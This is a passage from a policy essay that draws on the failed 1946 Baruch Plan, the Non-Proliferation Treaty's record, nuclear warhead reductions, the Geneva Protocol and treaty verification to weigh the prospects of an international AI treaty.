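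A smaller accident might make the race worse. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. Truman reasoned similarly in 1950. If a Chinese model caused the next serious accident, many people in Washington would probably want tighter chip controls before they wanted a treaty. Companies may also get used to minor accidents. On the day the companies signed the accord, OpenAI introduced products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

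Rivals may also disagree about what happened. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that one country could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation by another. Sweden could measure the fallout from Chernobyl for itself, but the company running a rogue AI agent would hold most of the evidence about it. If that company were American, Chinese officials would have reason to doubt its account, and the company would have reason to keep some details secret.

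Governments can reach some kinds of agreement while the cause of an accident is still disputed. In August 1986 Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that Chernobyl's operators were mainly to blame. Six years later an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency put much more of the blame on the reactor's design. Governments had adopted the reporting convention in the meantime, which was possible because a duty to report an accident does not depend on knowing why it happened. A cap on AI training would be harder to agree on after a disputed accident, because governments would first have to accept that the problem was the model's capabilities rather than a careless company or a hostile user.

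## The failed plan to put atomic energy under international control, 1945 to 1949

No one disputed that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, and by the end of December the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a UN commission on controlling atomic energy. The talks began while only the United States had atomic bombs and its main rival, the Soviet Union, hoped to catch up, as China hopes to in AI today.

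*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that in 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on controlling it. Bohr thought he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly wondered whether Bohr was a security risk. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, a senior government science administrator, drafted a plan in which governments would first share basic science and then open their facilities to inspectors. In the last stage, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

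The UN General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 and told it to work in stages, but did not decide what the stages would be or who would go first.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

That month the US State Department asked five consultants for a plan. One was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and the others were senior managers from industry and public power. They finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) in under eight weeks. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants, and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee they reported to.

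The consultants first considered having governments promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they kept the promise, but they rejected this plan. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, so an inspector would have to work out what the owner meant to do with the plutonium. Guarding a single uranium enrichment plant against theft would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research of their own would not recognise a new way of making bombs. A government that thought its rival was cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

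Barnard and colleagues proposed instead to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Countries could still run research reactors and some power stations, and use medical isotopes, if they had a licence.

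This would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, a national mine would break the treaty whatever its purpose. Its opening would be a "red light", and inspectors would not have to prove intent. A government might hide one mine or laboratory, but the consultants thought that no one could hide everything needed to get from ore to a useful number of bombs.

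The plan also called for the authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among countries in case the agreement broke down. If one government seized those on its territory, the others could take over the ones on theirs, and they would all start the new arms race from roughly the same place.

The plan's technical weak point was denaturing, which meant mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element so that it would not explode. The consultants considered large power reactors safe because the reactors would burn denatured fuel, though they admitted that a government could reverse the denaturing with enough effort. Less than two weeks after the plan's publication, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had to gather the project's scientists to judge how much safety denaturing gave, according to a Department of State press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*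 (1946). Denaturing never worked as hoped, and without it the authority would have had to run or closely guard far more of the nuclear industry.

### What Baruch changed, and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of it. He kept the international authority but gave private companies a larger role in mining and refining. He also wanted violators to be punished without fail. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the commission on 14 June, Baruch (1946) said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

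Bush's draft already had the United States disarming last, though Baruch often gets the blame for that order. Acheson's committee also pointed out, in the letter it attached to the consultants' report, that the United States could go on making bombs after the authority had started work. The consultants wanted to begin with a survey of the world's uranium, which would have exposed Soviet secrets early. They had left the order of steps to negotiation, and Baruch made it a condition.

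Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that reversed the order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all of them within three months of the treaty taking effect.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them, with less control of mining | Governments keep them |
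| First step | Survey and control of uranium | The same | A ban on making and using bombs |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a stage to be negotiated | It gives them up once controls work | It destroys them within three months |
| Response to cheating | Other countries act, alone or together | International penalties without a veto | Penalties under each country's own law; the veto stays |

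At the end of December 1946 the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal", but it was better evidence of how many governments on the commission were friendly to the United States. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which could also veto it in the Security Council.

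The talks went on for almost three more years. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, recounts that the Security Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947 and that the commission reported a stalemate in May 1948. The Soviet position moved a little. Documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that in November 1946 Molotov suggested to Stalin that they add an international control body, set up through the Security Council. In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that a ban and a control system take effect at the same time. But a government could destroy its bombs in weeks, while a control system would take years to build, so in practice the United States would still have disarmed first.

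The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, and the commission's members suspended their talks that November.

### The order of steps

Both governments said they wanted a world without national atomic bombs, but neither would take the first risk. If the United States destroyed its bombs first, the Soviet Union could refuse inspections and build the only bombs in the world. Revealing Soviet mines and factories first would give American planners targets if the United States then kept its bombs.

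A simple game shows how much trust this required. An arms race is worth 0 to each country, and a completed agreement is worth 10. A country that does its part and then sees the other stop loses 30. If *p* is the chance that the other country finishes, the first mover can expect 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is more than 75 percent. Two governments that wanted the agreement could still fail to reach it if each put the other's chance of finishing at 60 percent. The first country will never move if it knows that the second would do better by stopping than by finishing.

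Stages are supposed to solve this by making each risk smaller. If a country lost only 3 by going first when the other stopped, it would need to be only about 23 percent confident that the other would continue. This is why trade in small matching steps can work between rivals.

Small steps were hard to devise in 1946 because each side would have had to reveal information it could not take back. A survey of Soviet uranium would have given away secrets, and Moscow had reason to fear an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe describe American generals and newspaper columnists who wanted to use force before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. On the American side, Acheson's committee estimated that the scientific facts needed to start the talks could shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

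The United States also had too few bombs to trade them away gradually. A military plan of January 1946 assumed that a war would require 196, and at the end of that year the country had about seven. Hiding three or four would have been a serious breach, and no one knew how to rule it out.

Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, thought Baruch's stages were unfair. He argued that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted information on both before deciding whether to continue. Under the terms summarised in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the UN commission would also have decided when each stage was complete. The Soviet Union had just one reliable supporter on the commission, so the American side could have delayed its own disarmament by finding each Soviet step inadequate.

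The United States might have done better to begin by halting bomb production. It would have kept its few bombs and the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, so it could have started again if the talks failed. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* objected that Baruch's plan let production continue through most of the transition. American generals would have resisted a halt, since they already had far fewer bombs than they wanted, and Soviet officials would have wanted proof that production had stopped. But a halt would have let the United States test Soviet intentions without giving up much.

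### Why the talks failed

Stalin would probably have failed that test. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he was fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the project. The Digital Archive finds that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

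Gromyko added that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up the American bomb, so the Soviet decision was partly a response to the United States. An earlier or more generous offer could conceivably have changed it. This seems unlikely, though, because even without bombs the United States would have known how to make them, and the Soviet Union would not.

The American offer was half-hearted too. By the time Baruch presented it in mid-1946, the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch's team preferred no deal to further concessions, because they thought the United States would dominate atomic weapons for decades. Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann considered almost irrelevant, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever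 the voting rules were.

*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that Oppenheimer later called Baruch's plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Wu faults American planners for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. These criticisms are fair, but a better offer would still have required Stalin to let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union.

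Secrecy probably harmed American judgment more than it hindered the Soviet bomb programme. Soviet spies had already obtained information from inside the American project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of an official American report on how the bomb was made. Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this partly on a secret American effort to buy up the world's uranium. Because he would not discuss that effort, scientists who expected a Soviet bomb within about four years could not properly challenge his estimate. Truman believed Groves, so he expected the American monopoly to last and had little reason to trade it away.

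In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring turned many Americans against sharing anything. Historians disagree about how much the spying itself changed American policy.

Distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union had been growing since early 1945, as they quarrelled over Poland, Germany and Iran. This helps explain why neither government would make the first concession. But their suspicions were largely correct, since Stalin was building a bomb and the United States was in no hurry to give up its own. Friendlier relations would have helped only if they had led the two governments to change those plans.

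Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were so many obstacles to international control that clearer thinking in Washington would probably not have been enough to achieve it. They list a few changes that might have been enough, including Stalin's death in 1945, fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, and leaders who feared an arms race far more. They also list equality in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made a balanced bargain easier to find. This supports McGuire's view that rivals sign agreements when they are equally strong, though one failure under Stalin is too little evidence for a general rule.

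A narrower agreement, such as a halt in American production in return for limited Soviet disclosures, would have had a better chance than any of the three plans. But it would not have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and there is no sign that Stalin wanted such an agreement.

### Who supported control, and for how long

Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that the idea of international control got as far as it did. For a few months, official American policy was to hand the most dangerous parts of the new atomic industry to an international body. They attribute this to fear of the bomb, the recent war, and scientists whose new fame gave them access to newspapers and Congress.

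Much of this support was shallow. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came to support international control after he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviet Union. He later set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy inside his own department. Baruch supported control only on terms that required the United States to give up little. By the middle of 1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks. On this evidence, some of the 22 leaders who signed September's appeal for an AI institution may withdraw their support if membership requires them to give up much.

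American public opinion on the bomb was inconsistent. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long. A month later 67 percent wanted the main powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 percent favoured control through the UN Security Council. Politicians could find support for almost any policy in these polls, and officials such as Groves worked hard to shape public opinion.

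Scientists were indispensable in writing the plan and much better than Groves at predicting the Soviet bomb, but they were less skilled at politics. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after one meeting and kept him at a distance. In 1946, scientists put more effort into keeping American atomic energy out of military hands than into studying the plan for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe advise technical experts to learn how governments work and find political allies, which may do more good than a little extra research.

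### The comparison with AI

In a history for Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine, Summerscales quotes the laboratory's historian Nic Lewis asking, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" Lewis thinks the Baruch Plan shows the need for a large international coalition acting in good faith. That is a strange lesson to take from 1946, because Barnard and colleagues designed their international authority in the belief that no treaty that depended on good faith could survive, and the plan failed because the two main governments had too little good faith even to begin.

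A better reason for the comparison is that the United States again has a lead it may soon lose. McGuire estimates that Chinese developers will match today's American models well before talks as long as the UN commission's could finish. As in 1946, American officials disagree about how long the lead will last, and those who expect it to grow have the least reason to negotiate now.

Some of the ideas have also survived. The MIRI draft treats any large chip cluster outside a monitored site as a violation, whatever it is computing, just as the consultants would have treated a national uranium mine. Plans for chips that enforce a treaty by themselves resemble denaturing, because negotiators would rely on a technical fix before anyone had shown that it worked.

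The order of steps may be easier to manage in an AI treaty. In 1946 only the United States had bombs, so it and the Soviet Union had no similar concessions to exchange. The United States and China both have large data centres and advanced models, so each could admit inspectors to one site, or pause one training run, on the same day. Equal limits would be contentious because the United States has more computing power, but neither country would have to give up everything while the other only promised to admit inspectors.

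Private ownership of AI makes the 1946 plan a weaker precedent for an AI treaty. The American government owned its bomb plants, and Truman could have ordered them to stop. Today private firms own most of the AI chips and employ most of the researchers, so an authority like the one proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have to take over parts of the world's largest companies. Uranium also had few commercial uses in 1946, while AI is already a major business, so a government that handed over control of AI would lose income as well as military power.

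AI also has no equivalent of the Soviet test, which the United States detected in September 1949 when its aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion. American officials then knew that their monopoly was over. An AI company can keep its best model secret, and a rival government may not learn for months that it has fallen behind. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little extra advantage once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which a lead stops mattering. Both differences make it harder for a government to judge what it would risk by going first.

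In 2021 they also thought AI research was much more open than the bomb project had been. The gap has narrowed since Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, so their warnings about secrecy now apply more directly. If only a few officials and company employees know what the strongest models can do, outsiders will find it as hard to check those insiders' forecasts as scientists found it to check Groves's.

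Most current proposals leave AI in the hands of companies and governments and rely on inspection, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. Barnard and colleagues rejected a similar arrangement for atomic energy because they expected governments that owned dangerous plants to stay rivals and keep looking for ways around the inspectors.

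## Whether arms control treaties change what states do

The nuclear treaties that governments signed in later decades left nuclear plants and weapons under national control, and most parties have kept most of their promises. This compliance is weaker evidence that treaties change what states do than it seems, because a government that never wanted the bomb gives up nothing by renouncing it and would have behaved the same way without signing anything.

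Countries that join a treaty differ from those that stay out, so comparing the two groups may lead people to credit the treaty with a difference that was already there. Social scientists call this a selection effect. Suppose that 100 countries could build a bomb. Eighty do not want one, and half of the other 20 will build one unless something stops them. If a treaty has no effect, the 80 join, the 20 stay out, and ten of those 20 build the bomb. If the treaty works, pressure from other governments brings in 16 of the 20, inspections stop all 16, and two of the remaining four build it. In both cases no member builds the bomb and half of the nonmembers do, so comparing the two groups cannot show whether the treaty worked.

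| | Members that build the bomb | Outsiders that build the bomb | New nuclear powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty has no effect | 0 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 10 |
| The treaty works | 0 of 96 | 2 of 4 | 2 |

In both cases, no member builds the bomb and half of the outsiders do, but the treaty prevents eight new nuclear powers in one case and none in the other. To tell which case matches reality, a researcher would have to know what the 16 reluctant members would have done without the treaty. Those governments have good reason to pretend that they were never interested in the bomb.

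### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets different duties for nuclear-weapon states and all other parties. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. This includes China, which first tested in 1964, but excludes India, which first tested in 1974. Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons or help others to make them. Article II forbids all other parties to make or acquire them, and Article III puts all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards.

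In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy, and Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. Inspectors can check whether a country is diverting uranium, but a government can negotiate for decades without giving up any warheads. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. The treaty's initial 25-year term gave non-nuclear members some leverage, but in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

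People who think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked often cite Kennedy (1963), who said in *The President's News Conference* that he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Four countries had nuclear weapons then, and nine have them now.

However, Kennedy's forecast is a poor baseline for judging the NPT, which did not open for signature until five years later. He was answering a question about the test ban, and he said proliferation would speed up "unless we are successful" in getting one. He got a partial ban that August. He was also defending the talks against critics in Congress, so he had reason to stress the danger.

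### What the statistics show

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Danny Bressler's essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, reviews 13 studies that looked for a link between the treaty and proliferation. Six found less proliferation where the treaty applied, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Nuclear programmes are secret and few countries have built a bomb, so changing the estimated start dates of one or two programmes can change a study's conclusion.

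In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for selection into the NPT. They treated each country in each year as a separate case and estimated how likely the country was to have joined the treaty by that year. They then paired members with otherwise similar non-members. In these pairs, non-members had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members.

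This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrained its members, but its strength depends on how well the pairs match. Two countries can look alike in the data when one government has privately ruled out nuclear weapons and the other has not. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Bressler accepts that as strong evidence but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question, because no one assigned countries to the treaty at random.

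There is direct evidence that governments select themselves into similar treaties. *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, by Fuhrmann and Li, found that countries with military conflicts or nuclear resources, which might lead them to want a bomb, were less likely to ratify regional agreements banning nuclear weapons from places such as Latin America. If the same is true of the NPT in ways the matching missed, the sixfold difference exaggerates the treaty's effect. Only a lot of hidden selection would remove the effect altogether.

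### Alliances, pressure and cost

Many countries had other reasons not to build a bomb. West Germany and Japan were rich and technically capable, but American forces protected them. The Soviet Union kept its allies from acquiring nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, also by Bressler, recounts that China's 1964 test surprised both superpowers and led them to work together on the treaty. Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in *The Hegemon’s Tool Kit* that the non-proliferation system "needed the United States to become widespread".

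The expense of a bomb must have discouraged some poorer countries, but it explains less about the dozens of states that now have the money and knowledge to build one. The prospect of punishment might deter those states more. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) finds that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has stopped countries from starting nuclear programmes, though actual sanctions have rarely stopped programmes already under way. The governments most dependent on the United States never start, so Washington ends up sanctioning isolated regimes that can withstand it. The selection effect here works in the opposite direction, because looking only at those cases would suggest that sanctions fail.

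The NPT's effect on individual countries is hard to separate from other influences. South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, so it had already decided to disarm when it joined. Taiwan ratified in 1970 but kept a covert programme until 1988, when a senior scientist defected and the United States made it shut down a reactor. South Korea ratified under American pressure in 1975 while trying to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, and cancelled the purchase the next year.

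In Taiwan and South Korea, American pressure probably mattered more than the NPT, but the treaty made that pressure easier to apply. It gave inspectors a right to enter and made a secret weapons programme a breach of a promise to every other member. It could also constrain a later government that regretted joining, because expelling the inspectors would alert everyone to its plans. The NPT probably prevented some proliferation, mostly in countries that also risked losing an ally or a trading partner.

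### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. The following year it announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision one day before it took effect. It froze its main reactor in 1994 under a deal with the United States. After that deal collapsed, North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, arguing that it had to give only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

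Bressler sees this as partial support for the treaty, since North Korea evidently wanted the inspectors gone before it finished a weapon. But North Korea faced little penalty for leaving. The UN Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, and the country now has about 60 warheads.

Iran has been a member of the NPT since 1970 and has no known nuclear weapon. It hid an enrichment programme for years, and IAEA reports from 2003 exposed much of it. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. According to Perry World House, the two countries have so far failed to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities or force it to give up its programme in negotiations. At the treaty's review conference in May, the American delegate said that Iran was refusing inspectors access and had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian use.

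In *Enforcement*, a chapter of his book *Signing Away the Bomb*, the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow finds that countries that break the rules are less likely to face severe punishment if they belong to more of the agreements connected with the NPT. Iran's treatment may fit that pattern, because it never ratified the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement. Other governments could still conclude that leaving the NPT is safer than staying in it, since North Korea left, built nuclear weapons and has not been attacked, while Iran stayed and foreign aircraft bombed sites that the IAEA was supposed to inspect.

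### Why there are fewer warheads

The NPT mostly restrained countries without nuclear weapons. Agreements between the superpowers were supposed to deal with the weapons that already existed. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world's stock of warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, and an update puts it at 12,187 at the start of 2026. Most of this 83 percent fall happened in the 1990s.

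Young (2016), in *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*, attributes most of the American cuts in those years to a unilateral decision by President George H. W. Bush, although the timing seems to point to START I, which the two superpowers signed in July 1991. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons and destroy many of them, whatever Moscow did. His officials, who feared that a collapsing Soviet Union might lose control of its warheads, had prepared the plan in three weeks. Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later.

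The American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads to 10,979 in four years. In November 1991, US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to destroy between 4,000 and 9,000 short-range warheads on its own initiative (National Security Archive, 1991).

By a rough calculation, the treaties account for at most about a fifth of the 58,000 warheads by which the world total fell. START I made the two countries phase out a little over 8,000 warheads between them, and the missiles that the INF Treaty eliminated carried perhaps 4,000 more. The true share is lower, because neither treaty required anyone to destroy the warheads themselves, and the end of the Cold War would have brought some of the cuts anyway.

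The treaties may have helped in ways this sum leaves out. Bush acted two months after signing START I, when he already expected American inspectors to be able to count Soviet long-range missiles. He might have been more cautious without that assurance.

The unilateral promises were also politically rather than legally binding, and Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that no one could verify them. A treaty could have provided both legal force and verification. Bush kept the option of returning the weapons to ships in a crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Kristensen and colleagues think that Russia still has about 1,800 short-range warheads, and no foreign inspector has ever had the right to count them.

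New START offers a little evidence that treaty limits can restrain states. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads under a limit of 1,550, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. Since Russia stopped one short, it would probably have deployed more without the limit. However, the treaty's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers was not restraining Russia, which had only 540.

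### Poison gas and the fear of retaliation

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 shows how easily people can credit a treaty for restraint that came from fear of retaliation. Poison gas caused about a million casualties in the First World War. The protocol banned its use in war, and Europe's armies fought the Second World War almost without it. But many governments had joined on the condition that they could use gas against anyone who used it first. If the protocol itself restrained them, its parties should have behaved differently from countries that had not joined.

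| War | Was the side with gas bound by the protocol? | Could its enemy reply with gas? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935 to 1936 | Yes | No | Italy used gas |
| Japan against China, 1937 to 1945 | No | Hardly | Japan used gas |
| Germany against Britain and the Soviet Union, 1939 to 1945 | Yes | Yes | Neither side used gas as a battlefield weapon on any large scale |
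| United States against Japan, 1941 to 1945 | No | Yes, though less by 1945 | The United States did not use gas |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980 to 1988 | Yes | Hardly | Iraq used gas |

The victim's ability to retaliate predicts these results much better than the law does. Germany had invented nerve agents far deadlier than any chemical weapon the Allies had, but in 1943 its experts mistakenly told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too, which discouraged Germany from using them. In its death camps, where the victims could not retaliate, Germany murdered well over a million people with gas.

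In July 1944 Churchill asked his military planners for a cold-blooded study of gas attacks on German cities. They advised against the attacks, partly because Germany would retaliate against British cities. Churchill gave way, but complained that he could not fight the clergy and the generals at the same time. He must therefore have thought that moral opinion had some influence.

Deterrence explains less fully why the United States did not use gas against Japan. By early 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate, and American planners considered using gas on islands where Japanese troops were fighting from caves. The United States had not ratified the protocol, but Roosevelt loathed gas and had publicly promised not to use it first. His restraint came from a widespread revulsion at gas, which the protocol expressed and may have strengthened.

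The protocol may also have made deterrence simpler. Because it banned all gas, any use was an obvious violation, and soldiers would know within minutes if the enemy had used it. A ban on letting AI choose targets would lack this advantage, because the people under attack could not tell whether a person or a program had chosen them.

### How the nuclear treaties ended

Another way to judge a treaty is to look at what its parties do once it no longer binds them. Three of the main treaties between Washington and Moscow have now ended.

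| Treaty | In force | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 to 2002 | The United States withdrew to build defences against small missile attacks | Russia abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles |
| INF Treaty | 1988 to 2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile | The United States tested a missile of the forbidden range 16 days later |
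| New START | 2011 to February 2026 | It expired; Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 | Official data on the two arsenals stopped |

The INF Treaty had clearly restrained the United States. It had also restrained Russia for most of the time it was in force, though not at the end if the American accusation of a violation was right. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that Russia has since used a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, against Ukraine and has deployed it in Belarus.

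The effect of the ABM Treaty is less clear. After leaving it, the United States installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed at one site. The treaty would still have banned them, because they defend the whole country. But this modest build-up over two decades suggests that cost and technical difficulty had also been limiting missile defence. US defences may grow with the much larger "Golden Dome" system that President Trump announced in 2025.

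It is too early to judge the end of New START in the same way. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that Russia had offered to respect the old limits for another year and that Russia and China were urging Washington to consider the offer. The United States or Russia could expand its arsenal quickly by fitting more warheads to existing missiles, a method The Washington Times (2026) describes for both countries.

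The number of usable warheads was already rising before New START expired. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that 2025 was the ninth consecutive year of increases. The world total, which includes retired warheads, keeps falling only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling theirs. China, whose arsenal no treaty has ever limited, added about 20 warheads in 2025 and had roughly 620 in January 2026.

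The NPT is still in force, with 191 parties, but its members can no longer agree on much. Their review conference in May 2026 ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), three in a row had never failed before. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

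Flatoff and Kimball write that the five recognised nuclear powers quarrelled in public but cooperated to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists other deletions, including a reference to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The UN's disarmament chief pointed out afterwards that the treaty still binds all its members. But the conference's failure adds to the evidence that Article VI has restrained the nuclear powers much less than Article II has restrained the other members.

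*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

These figures slightly overstate a real decline. Governments need fewer new agreements once they have permanent ones, and they concluded several of those in the 1990s. A count of new agreements also leaves out countries that later join existing ones. For example, the IAEA approved its stricter inspection agreement in 1997, but most of the 133 countries that have accepted it did so after 2000.

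Wan and colleagues suggest that countries worried about autonomous weapons could stop waiting for the great powers and write their own treaty, as a group of governments did for cluster munitions. Negotiations on that treaty began in 2007, and 111 states signed it. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Lithuania, which fears a Russian attack, withdrew in 2025. The treaty has made cluster munitions more embarrassing to use, but its membership is close to what we would expect if states mainly join treaties they would have complied with anyway.

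### When a treaty lapses

The ABM and INF treaties were supposed to last indefinitely, and each lasted about 30 years, which is longer than most governments plan for. It would be harsh to call them failures because they ended, particularly the INF Treaty. It removed missiles that could have started a nuclear war within minutes, when the superpowers still thought they might fight. By the time it ended, the confrontation it was written for had been over for almost three decades.

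The value of a treaty that lapses while the danger continues depends on what people do while it is in force. Suppose a technology carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and a treaty halves that chance for 30 years. The risk over those 30 years falls from 26 percent to 14 percent. If the annual risk then returns to 1 percent, the risk over a full century falls only from 63 percent to 57 percent. If researchers use the 30 years to find a way to cut the later annual risk to 0.1 percent, the risk over the century falls to 20 percent.

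An AI treaty would therefore be worth having even if everyone expected it to end, as long as safety research advanced while it lasted. But its end could be more abrupt than the end of nuclear treaties has been. If a treaty limited the size of training runs but not research, developers could apply years of efficiency gains all at once when it lapsed. Companies might also have stockpiled chips in the meantime.

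The MIRI draft's rules on research and withdrawal would reduce this jump, but no one could easily make a great power that left the treaty give up its chips. Even North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium when it left the NPT.

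## Whether compliance can be checked, from missiles to computer chips

North Korea at least announced that it was leaving the NPT. A government that stays in a treaty and cheats gives no such notice, so before signing, rivals usually want to know that they will be able to check on each other. In principle, any government could prove its compliance by letting foreign inspectors go wherever they liked. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom offer this because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating also tend to see things that would help their own country in a war.

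### Reassurance and secrecy

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a treaty can work only if the chance of detection is high enough to deter cheating and whatever else the inspectors learn does not give their country too much of a military advantage.

Suppose that a treaty is worth 5 to a government and that undetected cheating would gain it 6 more, while getting caught would end the treaty and leave it with nothing. The government will comply only if the chance of getting caught is at least 55 percent. If its rival has a 30 percent chance of catching it with satellites alone and an 80 percent chance with inspectors as well, the rival will insist on inspectors. But if the inspectors would also learn secrets whose loss would harm the government by 7, the government does better to refuse the treaty, even if it never meant to cheat.

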